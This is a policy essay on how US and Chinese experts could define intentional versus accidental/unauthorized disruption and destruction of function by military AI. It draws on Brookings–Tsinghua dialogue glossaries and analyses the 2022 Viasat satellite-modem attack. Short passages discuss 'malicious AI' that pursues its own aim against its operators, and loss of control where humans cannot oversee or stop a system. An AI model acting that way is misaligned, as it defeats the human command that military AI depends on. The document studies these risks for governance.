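# Intentional and accidental disruption and destruction of function by military AI: the problem of agreed definitions

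## The four categories proposed for military AI

Armed forces are building artificial intelligence into the equipment they use to watch, communicate and fight. An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, a sensor, or a command or support system that depends on an AI model to operate. An AI model is a computer program that recognizes patterns, makes predictions or selects actions. Examples of these systems include a drone that picks out ships from camera images and software that sorts intelligence reports for a commander. When such a system interferes with another country's equipment, that country's government has to judge, perhaps within minutes, whether anybody ordered the interference and whether the damage will last. The United States and China, which lead the world in developing these systems, have no agreed definitions for making either judgment.

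In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson proposes four categories to address the lack of agreed definitions: intentional disruption of function, intentional destruction of function, and an "accidental/unauthorized" version of each. Sisson is a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, which published the proposal in late 2025 along with replies from three American and Chinese experts. Colin Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy from 2021 to 2023 and now directs an institute at Stanford University. Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian work at the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The center posted Xiao's contribution (2025) on its own site on 18 November 2025.

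### The talks behind the publication

All four authors take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and the Tsinghua center have run since October 2019. This is a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts and former officials from different countries. Track I talks are between diplomats and serving officials. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Vincent (2024), in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, that people can talk candidly in such a setting when their governments might be unable to.

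The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met for 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the early meetings, which took place in neutral countries. The teams agreed on some points fairly easily. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) records a common view that AI-enabled weapons should respect the legal principles of distinction (attacking fighters, not civilians) and proportionality (keeping civilian harm in scale with the military gain), and that humans must keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

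The two teams had more trouble with terminology. The transcript of a public event in January 2025 describes the lack of shared definitions as an early limit on how precisely each side could understand the other (Brookings, 2025). In response, the teams produced parallel glossaries, one written by each side's experts. The American glossary has no entry for disruption or destruction of function.

The four categories are one scholar's proposal and do not bind any government. Sun and Xiao both welcome the model that includes them, but neither addresses the definitions the categories would need.

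### How a crisis unfolds in Sisson's model

Sisson's starting concern is protecting civilians. Governments can do this by making a military crisis that involves AI less likely, which Sisson calls governance, or by limiting the harm once a crisis has begun, which Sisson calls preparedness. The model is meant for governance. It divides a crisis between states into four phases so that negotiators can look at what might start a crisis and decide what to regulate first.

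In the initiation phase, the source is either a technical failure in an AI-enabled system or a government's decision to use such a system in a provocative or dangerous way, knowingly or unknowingly.

The next category is action, the part that other countries can see. Sisson observes that states perceive both technical failures and government uses as actions by the system. This point gets only one sentence but deserves more weight, because a missile launched by a software fault looks the same on another country's radar as one that somebody fired.

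The action's effects may include civilian deaths or injuries, destruction of the infrastructure that civilian life depends on, damage to military capabilities, and harm to the natural environment. In the response phase, the injured state can try to contain the damage at home, send its forces against the military that it identifies as the attacker, or retaliate. Finding out who caused an event, known as attribution, is difficult. If the response also relies on AI-enabled systems, each one creates another opportunity for failure or provocation, and the crisis can escalate.

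Sisson divides the sources of a crisis further. On the technical side there are three types of failure:

- an identifiable error in the AI model, which Sisson also calls an innocent or normal error;
- an unidentifiable error, a heading that covers both the "black-box problem" (nobody can trace why the model produced its output) and "malicious AI";
- unintentional distortion of a signal by the natural world, including space, as when a solar storm throws off satellite navigation.

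Sisson lists four types of use on the government side. Disruption, whether intentional or accidental/unauthorized, can be corruption, distortion, denial or flooding. Sisson does not explain these words, but in ordinary technical usage corruption alters data, distortion alters a signal, denial shuts users out of a channel or service, and flooding overwhelms a system with more traffic than it can handle. Destruction can be cyber, in which malicious code ruins a system, or kinetic, which involves physical force such as a missile strike.

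No agreed definitions exist, so any discussion of the categories needs working ones. A function is what a system is there to do, such as carrying messages, tracking aircraft or guiding a missile. Disruption is reversible interference that stops, weakens or falsifies a function. Destruction is the loss of a function that cannot be restored without repair or replacement. An effect is intentional if the state ordered or approved the act and meant to cause the effect, and accidental if the state's forces or systems caused it without anyone meaning to. It is unauthorized if someone caused it on purpose without approval from those entitled to decide. A technical failure is a fault in the model, its data or its signals that starts an event without a decision to act.

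### Kahl's request for definitions

After listing the possible sources of a crisis, Sisson offers three ways to decide which to govern first. Governments could rank them by risk, the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its harm. They could count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system might set off a crisis. Or they could rank by maturity and deal first with the systems closest to military service. Sisson concedes that there is no accepted method for estimating the probabilities, that some scenarios will not be foreseen, and that predictions about product development go out of date. Sun agrees about the probabilities, explaining that there is too little data on real failures of AI in military settings.

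Two governments cannot pool their records of accidental disruptions, or compare how often they happen, until they agree on what counts as one. Kahl suggests exploring eight measures. The first is a joint classification of failures and incidents by risk, volume and time, and the second is a set of mutual definitions of "dangerous AI-enabled military actions" that names each of Sisson's four categories. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose an official channel and list shared definitions first among its tasks.

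Kahl presents the eight measures as candidates for "no-regrets" steps, worth taking even if larger agreements never come. Several are confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary and make a rival's conduct easier to interpret, such as notifying the other side of an exercise. Kahl doubts that the two countries could easily verify a treaty on military AI, because outsiders can hardly tell which drones or satellites use AI. This is a practical reason to start with something more modest. A definition requires no inspectors, but it restrains nobody by itself, and Kahl does not draft one.

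Sisson and Kahl word the categories slightly differently, and the difference matters for anyone trying to define them. Sisson treats them as types of government use and places them in the initiation phase, where the cause of an event lies. Kahl calls them actions, the word Sisson keeps for what other states observe. A definition based on causes would depend on what the acting state knew and ordered, which the other side usually cannot see. A definition based on observable actions would be easier to apply from outside, but observation alone cannot distinguish an accident from an attack, so it would be hard to include the word "intentional" in such a definition.

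Sisson should not be faulted for leaving this unsettled. In a closing comment, Sisson says that the model's goal is "not to prove or to predict" but to be useful. Much discussion of military AI, in Sisson's view, is either too technical for decision-makers or too abstract to yield any principle. The model is deliberately simple and is meant to shift talks from describing real or imagined events to discussing concepts and values. Four rough labels may well be enough to organize a conversation between experts, but Kahl wants more from them, because officials will consult an agreed definition when an event has just occurred and they need to know which label fits.

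### One drone, four categories

In an invented example, country A sends a patrol drone over the sea where a frigate from country B is sailing. An AI model on board steers the drone and manages its radio transmitter. As the drone passes, the frigate's radio link to its headquarters ashore stops working. Each of the four categories corresponds to a version of this example, and the versions differ only in whether A intended the loss and whether the loss is permanent.

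| | The link returns when the drone stops transmitting | The frigate's receiver burns out and needs replacing |
|---|---|---|
| **A's command ordered the drone to cause this result** | Intentional disruption of function | Intentional destruction of function |
| **A's command neither ordered nor approved it** | Accidental/unauthorized disruption of function | Accidental/unauthorized destruction of function |

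Suppose A's fleet command tells the drone to jam the frigate for ten minutes. The link comes back as soon as the jamming ends, so this is intentional disruption, in the form Sisson calls denial. If the command instead orders a burst of radio energy strong enough to ruin the receiver, the result is intentional destruction.

Disruption and destruction can also occur without an order. The disruption is accidental if the drone is sending video home and its transmissions happen to drown out the frigate's channel until the drone flies on. If a technician has set the transmitter's power far too high and it unintentionally burns out the receiver, that is accidental destruction. The lower row of the table also includes the case of an officer at A's drone base who dislikes the frigate's presence and switches on the jammer against standing orders.

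In the frigate example, all of these cases begin with a silent radio. B's technicians can examine the receiver to find out whether the loss is permanent, but not whether A intended it. The evidence of intent is in A's orders, software logs and officers' memories, and A has good reason to be selective about what it shares. Xiao expects the difficulty to grow as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, because governments may find it harder to distinguish between a malfunction, an unintended escalation and a deliberate attack. Sun proposes that crisis communication channels include technical means of distinguishing real failures from hostile acts, but does not specify those means.

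### What the categories leave open

The example was easy to classify because it assumed everyone knew which function was at stake, but Sisson does not define "function". If the function is "this radio carries messages", then a burned-out receiver destroys it. If the function is "the frigate can receive orders", and a satellite terminal takes over within seconds, the frigate has lost hardware but almost no function. A and B could agree on every fact and still classify the event differently, each choosing the level of description that suits it. The amount of interference raises a similar problem, since a link slowed to half its speed still partly works. And if the drone had sent false messages over the link, the radio would not have gone silent, but the harm could have been much worse.

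Permanence is also less simple than two columns suggest. Under the working definitions, a blown fuse that a sailor replaces in five minutes counts as destruction, while three weeks of continuous jamming count as disruption. Few naval officers would consider the blown fuse more serious. The literature on satellites, which is not specific to AI, treats permanence as a matter of degree. *Achieving Alliance Space Deterrence* (Richter, 2024) places threats along a continuum from reversible to irreversible. The Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on spacecraft describes lasers and high-power microwaves that an attacker can adjust either to blind a sensor temporarily or to burn out its components. Changing the setting on such a weapon can therefore move an event from one of Sisson's categories to another.

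In Sisson's lists of forms, corruption, distortion, denial and flooding describe what happens to information or to a service, while "cyber" and "kinetic" describe the means of attack. The lists therefore overlap, because an attacker can flood a network by cyber means. They also leave a gap, because the burst of radio energy that ruined the frigate's receiver was neither malicious code nor physical impact. Sisson says that each type has many variations and may intend the lists only as illustrations, but a definition that copied them word for word would not cover the damage to the receiver.

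The label "accidental/unauthorized" covers two situations that call for different explanations. After an accident, A would want to show B that a setting or a piece of software was at fault and that A has corrected it. In the case of the officer's unauthorized jamming, the equipment worked and the failure was one of command, so B would want to hear about discipline and about who can switch on a jammer. The risk of a repeat also differs, because a software fault may be present in every drone of the same type, while a disobedient officer is one person. The joint label still has some merit, since both words mean that A's government did not choose the event, and that may be all B's leaders need to know in the first hour of a crisis. Even so, using separate terms would take little effort, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American participants compiled,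 already lists "intentional, accidental, or unauthorized" use as three things in its entry on crises that run out of control.

The label also fits poorly with Sisson's description of the four categories as sorting government decisions to use AI-enabled systems, because an unauthorized act is one that the government did not decide on. "Intentional" is imprecise too. Sisson allows that a government may act in an "unknowingly" provocative way. For example, A's fleet command might order ten minutes of jamming as a routine drill without realizing that the frigate uses the link for missile warnings. A would have meant to block the link but not to cut off the warnings, so whether it intentionally disrupted the warning function depends on whether intending the first effect is enough.

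The border between a technical failure and an accidental use is even harder to draw. Suppose the drone's model misreads the frigate's channel as empty and chooses it for sending video. That is an error in an AI model, so it is a technical failure. It is also interference that A's forces caused unintentionally, so it fits accidental disruption equally well. Sisson does not say where the line runs, and the two obvious places to draw it both have drawbacks. If launching the drone is enough to make the event a use, nearly every failure becomes an accidental use, since somebody always switched the system on. If only a human decision to transmit on that channel counts, more of the model's mishaps become technical failures as A leaves more choices to it, so a government could record fewer accidents simply by delegating more.

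Sisson classifies "malicious AI" as unidentifiable error, although a model that pursued its own aim against its operators' instructions would be more like the disobedient officer than a broken part.

Sun recommends detailed logs that sort errors by their nature and impact, together with regular reports on cases where a system's decisions differ sharply from what its operators expected, such as a drone that misidentifies a target. Over time, Sun argues, these records would help to distinguish errors caused by a model's limits from those with outside causes. A's investigators could use them to examine the loss of the frigate's link, but they might not persuade B, because A would keep the logs.

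Sun also suggests classifying risks by whether they come from governments, nonstate actors or flaws in the technology. Sisson's scheme covers only governments and flaws. If a criminal group took over A's drone and used it to jam the frigate, A's government would not have decided to do so and the model might not be flawed, but B would still see a drone with A's markings blocking its radio.

Finally, all four categories describe what a government does with an AI-enabled system and leave out what somebody might do to one. Suppose the roles were reversed and the frigate used an ordinary jammer, with no AI in it, to cut the drone's link to its operators. B would have disrupted a function intentionally, but the event would fall outside the scheme because B used no AI-enabled system. This would be true even if the drone, now on its own, went on to make a mistake that started the crisis. It would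 also be true if the crew used painted decoys to confuse the drone's model. Kahl's phrase "AI-enabled military actions" has the same limit. Negotiators could remove it by defining interference with a function regardless of whether AI is used in the interference, is its target, or both, but the definition would then cover every radio jammer in both fleets, and both navies may be unwilling to discuss those.

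## Why American and Chinese experts wrote separate glossaries

An agreed definition of "disruption" or "destruction" would have to use other words, such as "weapon", "system" and "control", that American and Chinese experts use differently. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have worked on this problem for most of their dialogue and still have two separate glossaries instead of a joint one.

### From mutual definitions to parallel lists

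The dialogue originally had a more ambitious goal. When Jack Shanahan joined around 2020, Vincent reports, the participants were working on mutual definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets on their own. Shanahan recalled that it took the Americans a while to realize that the Chinese experts had a different idea of what such a weapon was, and that the two sides were "talking past each other". They understood the difference only after both sides had written down their views. Word choice also caused trouble, since the Chinese might say "platform", or a word translated as "platform", where the Americans said "system".

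Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, also stresses the value of writing things down. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of the public event that January, Meserole describes memos that each side circulated before the early rounds. Meserole found the most useful ones to be those that set out how each side thought AI could fail. A terminology working group later worked on definitions.

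Brookings published the American glossary on 30 August 2024. The Tsinghua center CISS published the Chinese one, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms*, the same month. Both have the same five headings, which range from weapons to the relationship between humans and machines, and most of the same terms, but each team wrote its own definitions. The Americans borrowed from Pentagon documents where they could. The Chinese experts drew on military reference works, national technical standards and a paper that China had submitted to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

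The teams then turned to risk. At their meeting in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, Xiao Qian and Tucker Hamilton, a former chief of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, chaired a session on terminology. Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025) reports that the two sides discussed "over 20" terms. The summary of Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) gives the number as 20 and adds that the two sides then provided their own definitions for nine of them. Brookings added nine terms to its glossary on 15 March, and the Tsinghua center posted Part I a week later.

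The center's summary does not list its nine terms. Judging by its wording, both teams probably defined the nine terms on the American page: catastrophic risk, existential risk, AI controllability, AI governability, intentional escalation, unintentional escalation, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", strategic stability and dual-use technology.

On 20 January 2026 Brookings added one more term, which must be "loss of control" because it is the only risk entry left after those nine. Tsinghua CISS posted its own text on the term the same day, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), which is dated 28 December 2025.

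Brookings calls the glossaries parallel, but some accounts make them sound more unified than they are. In *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a China Daily report, Xu (2025) writes that Colin Kahl described a "shared glossary". Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped to pay for the talks, called it a "common glossary" at the January 2025 event. Xiao seems to have hoped for more than parallel glossaries. At the same event, Xiao pointed out that the five recognized nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions, and asked why China and the United States could not reach some consensus on one of their own.

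### The definitions side by side

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapon** | No entry for a weapon by itself. A weapons system is a "combination of one or more weapons with all related equipment" | Devices for attack or defense that "directly kill the enemy's effective forces", destroy its facilities or protect against attack |
| **Nonlethal weapon** | "intended to have reversible effects on personnel and materiel" | Disables a target quickly, with "the maximum probability of reversibility" |
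| **Autonomous weapon** | "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | "Unacceptable" if it is lethal, acts without any human control, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and evolves beyond human prediction |
| **Loss of control** | "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system" | The system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

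The entries on nonlethal weapons come closest to Melanie Sisson's distinction between disruption and destruction. Brookings contrasts weapons built to cause "definitive and permanent damage" with nonlethal ones, whose effects on people or equipment should be reversible. By that definition, a jammer that blocks a frigate's radio for ten minutes could count as a nonlethal weapon. It fits the Chinese definition of a weapon less well because it neither kills nor destroys anything, though it would fit better if its operators were using it to ward off an attack.

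Both teams treat reversibility as important, but the Chinese list also uses "irreversibility" to mean that nobody can stop an autonomous weapon once it is running. A weapon could be irreversible in this sense and do only temporary damage. Negotiators who defined disruption as reversible would have to specify whether they meant that its effects can be undone or that the operation can be stopped.

The American and Chinese definitions of autonomous weapons differ on ordinary cases. The American experts count an air defense battery that selects its own targets as an autonomous weapon, even if a supervisor can override it. Under the Chinese definition, the same battery cannot be "unacceptable", because a human can stop it. The Chinese experts class a highly autonomous weapon as "acceptable" if it stays under human control and humans can intervene at any time. Some weapons fit neither Chinese category,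 such as a missile that picks its own target after launch and cannot be recalled, but does not learn. If the two governments promised to report every accident with an autonomous weapon, both could report honestly and still count different events.

"Loss of control" is the term most relevant to accidents. In the earlier example, the patrol drone's model mistakes the frigate's channel for an empty one. The drone is not doing what its operators intended, so the first half of the Chinese definition already applies, but the American definition does not apply as long as the operators can see what is happening and order the drone to stop. An American official who heard a Chinese counterpart report a loss of control might think nobody could switch the machine off, when the counterpart meant a malfunction that lasted half a minute.

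The Chinese text also covers extremists who learn from an AI model how to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The American entry does not, and an American reader would probably call this misuse, since the model did what its user asked.

The American definitions of escalation are helpful despite their stiff wording. They define escalation as an increase in military activity that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant, or that provokes a response that crosses such a threshold. Escalation is intentional if a state intended it to occur, and unintentional if the state did not intend to cross the threshold or did not anticipate that its actions would do so. A state can therefore act on purpose and still escalate unintentionally. If the fleet command jams the frigate's link without knowing that the link carries missile warnings, it intends the jamming but not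 the resulting alarm. Sisson's categories don't include this distinction, but a definition of disruption could.

The definition of unintentional escalation refers to "a state's actions", and it is unclear whether these include an officer switching on a jammer against orders. The American entry for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" does mention unauthorized use. It covers two situations. In one, a design flaw or technical failure starts a chain reaction that governments cannot halt quickly, or at all. In the other, a government has made "intentional, accidental, or unauthorized" use of an AI-powered asset, and governments have little confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate the crisis or whether the other side's escalation is intentional.

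Unusually, this definition counts the crisis as out of control because the governments are unsure of each other's intentions, so nobody has to establish what those intentions were before using the term. Governments could therefore use it in the first hour, when they could not yet use a definition that required proof of intent. The drawback is that the same label covers both an attack and an accident, which governments would most want to tell apart.

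### Two legal tests for an act that nobody ordered

Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the Chinese text on loss of control. Li suggests borrowing two tests from international law that courts use to decide whether a state controls armed groups or individuals outside its own forces. Such control matters for legal attribution, which means treating an act as the state's own.

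As Tsinghua CISS summarizes the two tests, a state has "overall control" of an armed group if it organizes, coordinates or plans the group's military actions, in addition to financing, training, equipping or supporting it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state "gave direct orders for the actions in question". Li briefly proposes replacing the group or individual in each test with "the AI system", but does not work through an example.

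The tests give different results for the patrol drone. Country A built the drone, trained its model and planned its flight, but nobody told it to transmit on the frigate's channel. Under the overall control test, A controlled the drone, so the interference is A's act even though A did not intend it. Most people would describe an accident by A's forces the same way. Under the effective control test, A did not control the act because it never ordered it. A could then accept every fact about the incident and still deny that the interference was its act.

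The effective control test would also encourage delegation, because a navy that gave its drones fewer specific orders would be responsible for fewer of their acts. The result is even odder when the test is combined with Li's account, which treats anything short of control as a loss of control. Autonomous systems are designed to do things that nobody specifically ordered, so on a strict reading every such act would be a loss of control, even if the operators approved of it.

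Overall control is the better starting point for a definition of accidental disruption. It establishes whose act the interference was but not whether anyone meant it, so a second test for intent would still be necessary. It also produces a sensible result in a case that Sisson's categories miss. If criminals seized the drone and used it to jam the frigate, A would have paid for the drone and equipped it but not planned the operation, so A would lack overall control.

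The analogy is loose. The tests exist because a foreign sponsor may or may not be directing an armed group, whose members can refuse instructions. A drone in A's own fleet is A's equipment, so nobody would ask whether A had "overall control" of it, just as nobody asks this about a missile launched by a state's own crew. The tests don't naturally fit the disobedient officer either, since the officer belongs to A's armed forces. Li's idea may prove more useful when a state supplies an AI-enabled system to an ally or a militia and the system does something neither of them ordered.

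### Language, doctrine and interest

The glossaries differ partly because of language. Tsinghua CISS notes that Chinese has no exact equivalent of "chain of command" and offers "command relationship" as the nearest term. It offers "decision-making" for "decision point". The American entry describes a point in space and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision, while the Chinese one describes the whole process of receiving orders, judging the situation and deciding what to do. Li traces the two halves of the Chinese definition of loss of control to the ordinary word *shikong*, which can mean either that a thing stops working as intended or that people lose control of it.

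Shanahan's example of "system" and "platform" could matter a good deal in an agreement about function. In the American glossary, an unmanned platform is a vehicle with nobody aboard, while an unmanned aircraft system also includes the equipment, network and personnel that control the aircraft. The Chinese glossary defines an unmanned combat platform as a type of weapon system. If two governments promised not to disrupt each other's "platforms", an American lawyer might conclude that the promise did not cover the radio network, even though jamming it could stop the aircraft from doing its job without damaging it.

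Still, there is little evidence that language alone prevents the two sides from agreeing. The evidence consists of one American's recollections and a handful of dictionary entries, and Shanahan himself told Vincent that the problem was "more than translation". A pair of terms with an explanatory note would resolve most of these cases.

Differences in doctrine, the ideas that guide how armed forces plan and fight, are harder to fix with a note. The American definition of autonomous weapons has to cover everything that might need a review, because it comes from a Pentagon directive that regulates the department's own weapons. The Chinese categories come from a negotiating paper on which weapons the world should prohibit, so they single out an extreme type. The paper argues that general bans could undermine countries' legitimate defense, and that autonomy outside the "killing chain", the steps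 from observing a target to attacking it, raises no humanitarian concern, even in a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone. By that standard, the drone that blocked the frigate's radio would raise no humanitarian concern either, although the incident could start a crisis.

It is uncertain how closely these texts reflect what either military would do. Brookings states that none of its definitions is official or authoritative. There is less evidence for China. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution, said at the Brookings event that the United States had published policies on the use of AI in conflict, while the participants were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the report by Xiao and colleagues, cites a Chinese position paper on military AI and a global governance initiative. As Qi describes them, they call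 for prudence and human control, diplomatic principles that give no guidance on how the Chinese military would classify a malfunction.

Governments may also prefer to keep terms vague. A state that sometimes jams its rivals has little reason to help write a definition that would show the jamming was deliberate, when it could use a loose word such as "malfunction" to explain it as an accident. Kahl adds, in the publication by Sisson, that the transparency needed to build confidence in an agreement may create security risks by revealing weaknesses or helping spies.

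Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow in the dialogue's terminology working group, partly agrees with this view. Dong (2025) argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that governments choose the vocabulary of AI risk strategically. The United States emphasizes "existential risks" from the most advanced models, which makes American companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe prefers "ethics" and "trustworthy AI", which suit its experience as a regulator. China calls AI safety "a global public good", which Dong reads as a challenge to Western dominance.

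Dong's examples show governments choosing convenient words, but not deliberately keeping them vague. The evidence for deliberate vagueness is the weakest of all. A former senior American official told Vincent that the Chinese participants at first wanted to discuss broad principles and moved on to details after an exercise about an accident that neither side would have believed. This is one side's anonymous account of the other, and the Chinese participants may have preferred principles out of habit rather than strategy. American official language can be vague too. The Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that leaves open which levels are appropriate. No public record from the dialogue shows either government rejecting a definition to keep its options open.

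### The case for definitions that do not match

Xiao uses the security dilemma to explain why both sides would find precision risky even if neither meant any harm. Xiao credits the concept to the American political scientist John Herz, who proposed it in 1950. No authority stands above states to keep them safe, so each arms to protect itself. Other states cannot be sure that its purpose is defensive, so they arm too, and all of them end up less safe.

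In Sisson, Xiao finds the same pattern in AI. No binding global treaty covers the technology. American officials, wary of China's rise and of industrial programs such as "Made in China 2025", restricted exports of critical technologies, citing national security. Beijing saw the restrictions as an attempt to contain China, and the mistrust limited the scope for talks. Xiao recommends rebuilding basic trust through small steps, and suggests starting with a technical, academic discussion of risks like Sisson's.

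Qi accepts part of this account but thinks it is too kind to both governments. In the report by Xiao and colleagues, Qi writes that the predicament is "not simply" a security dilemma, because neither country wants only to preserve the status quo, and each hopes AI will change the balance in its favor. The disagreement affects how much a glossary can achieve. If Xiao is right, much of the danger comes from misreading, and clearer terms would reduce it. But governments with the aims Qi describes could understand each other perfectly and still want incompatible things, and each would push for the definition that didn't restrict its own plans. The differences over autonomous weapons fit Qi's account at least as well as Xiao's, since they concern what a ban would cover.

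Even on Qi's account, separate glossaries are useful. Xu reports that Dong defends them by saying the exercise is "about understanding why we define things differently". A joint text tends to settle disagreements with a phrase that each side can read its own way, whereas separate texts let later negotiators see what they still have to resolve. Separate texts also mean that neither team has to persuade its government to accept the other's wording.

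Meserole describes a more concrete benefit in the Brookings transcript. If each side believes the other does not understand how AI fails and is skipping safety work, each has a reason to cut corners and rush its own systems into service. The early memos weakened that reason by showing that both teams knew about the failures. They did this without agreed definitions, but they did not prove that either military would act on what its experts knew.

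Forrest credits the glossary with helping to bring about the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The glossary appeared three months before the agreement, but that is weak evidence that it contributed, and Forrest was speaking as a sponsor of the project.

Reading both glossaries has a modest, practical benefit in the case of the drone and the frigate. If A reports that it has lost control of its drone, officials in B who have read them will know to ask whether the drone only did something unintended or whether nobody can switch it off.

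## The 2022 Viasat attack: disruption or destruction?

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that linked customers to KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat. The attack is a good test of the border between disruption and destruction because thousands of the modems never worked again, although their electronics were undamaged. As far as published accounts show, neither the attack nor the modems used AI, so the case is relevant here only to how a loss of function should be classified.

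### What stopped working

KA-SAT provides broadband internet to Europe and parts of the Middle East. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published five weeks after the attack, describes two overlapping events. Shortly after 03:00 UTC, some modems in Ukraine began sending so much malicious traffic that many others had trouble staying online. Staff forced these modems off the network, but more took their place over the next several hours. Meanwhile, the number of connected modems was slowly falling. At about 04:15, large numbers across Europe began to drop out, and they did not try to reconnect.

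The attackers entered the part of the network from which technicians manage the modems, and from there they sent management commands to many of them at once. The commands overwrote key data in each modem's memory. The satellite and its ground stations were unharmed.

Estimates of the number of modems affected vary. Viasat at first spoke only of tens of thousands. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, cites an EU agency's count of at least 27,000. According to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*, Viasat's head of information security, Mark Colaluca, told a conference in Las Vegas in 2023 that the attack had left 40,000 to 45,000 modems inoperable, out of 110,000 to 120,000 on the network.

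Service came back unevenly, and thousands of customers were still offline in May. Viasat stabilized the network within days and repaired some modems with over-the-air updates. Where that did not work quickly enough, it supplied new modems, shipping nearly 30,000 to distributors by the end of March. The attackers tried to slow the recovery. CyberScoop reports that they flooded Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes so that disconnected modems could not reconnect, and that the flooding continued for several weeks.

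The effect on Ukraine's armed forces is disputed. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) describes an immediate and significant loss of communication for a military that relied on Viasat for command and control. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters in March 2022 of "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". He later explained the remark in *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, telling the journalist Kim Zetter that the satellite service had gone down but was a backup. He said the armed forces mainly used land lines, which still worked, and were able to coordinate.

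Some of Zetter's readers objected that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front, and that a backup matters most when the enemy is jamming the radios. Zhora also had an obvious reason to play down a Russian success. But a person who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zetter that it did not have enough Viasat equipment for the loss to be huge, and Zhora's original remark had not mentioned the military. The later account is more detailed and probably closer to the truth. If so, the attack completely stopped one means of communication but did much less to the function it served.

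Something similar happened in Germany, where the attack cut the satellite link to 5,800 wind turbines made by ENERCON. In its first statement, ENERCON said that the turbines went on generating power in automatic mode and that grid operators could still control them. The company had lost its own connection for remote monitoring and maintenance, so a technician had to travel to any turbine that developed a fault and reset it by hand. *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland*, the 2022 annual report of the German cybersecurity agency BSI, concludes that the power supply was probably unaffected. It also mentions a less publicized effect of the attack, on some of a rural district's emergency response equipment.

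### Who blamed Russia, and in what words

The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia on 10 May 2022, 75 days after the attack. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ukraine also blamed Russia, according to ZDNet's *Five Eyes pin Russia for pre-Ukraine invasion attack on Viasat*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it "almost certain" that Russia was responsible. Agence France-Presse reported in the South China Morning Post that Russia did not respond and that it routinely denies carrying out offensive cyber operations.

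The 75-day delay in attributing the attack did little harm, because Ukraine was already at war with Russia and did not need to know who had cut off its modems before deciding how to respond. Such a delay would matter far more in a crisis between two countries at peace. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that the US National Security Agency spent months working to attribute the attack definitively.

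The governments all blamed Russia but described the damage differently. The American secretary of state, Blinken (2022), said in *Attribution of Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine* that Russia had meant "to disrupt Ukrainian command and control" and that the attack had "disabled" satellite terminals. The European Union's *Russian cyber operations against Ukraine* refers to "outages and disruptions". The Danish Ministry of Defence used a stronger word in the title of its statement, *Russia behind destructive cyberattack against satellite equipment*. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022) cites Viasat as saying that tens of thousands of terminals were damaged, no longer worked and "cannot be repaired".

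The wording of these press statements was probably not meant as a choice between technical categories. Still, allies with the same intelligence and the same view of Russia used both "disrupt" and "destructive" for the same event, and rivals would have less reason to agree on a term.

### Undamaged modems that people replaced

If destruction requires physical damage, the modems were not destroyed. Viasat examined them, found no damage to any electrical or other physical component, and said a factory reset would fully restore them.

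Yet Viasat calls the commands "destructive" in its report, and they did destroy the data in the modems' memory. The US Department of Defense's *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of its law of war manual, includes among its examples operations that "destroy information resident in computers". Described that way, the attackers destroyed information to disrupt a service. Which word applies depends on whether one is describing the data, the modem or the internet connection.

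Under the working definition, a function is destroyed if nobody can restore it without repair or replacement. The modems that accepted an update over the air were therefore disrupted. The rest are harder to classify, because it is unclear whether a factory reset is a repair. If it is, restarting a crashed computer may be one too, in which case almost any software fault would count as destruction. If it is not, the remaining modems were also only disrupted, even those that were thrown away.

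The test also needs to distinguish equipment the owner had to replace from equipment the owner chose to replace. Viasat said it sent out new modems because this was the most efficient way to restore service. That is hard to reconcile with the British quotation about terminals that "cannot be repaired", which appeared six weeks after Viasat had reported the opposite. Perhaps Viasat meant that nobody could repair them remotely. A technician with the right tools could reset a modem in minutes, but a household in a country under invasion could not easily find such a technician.

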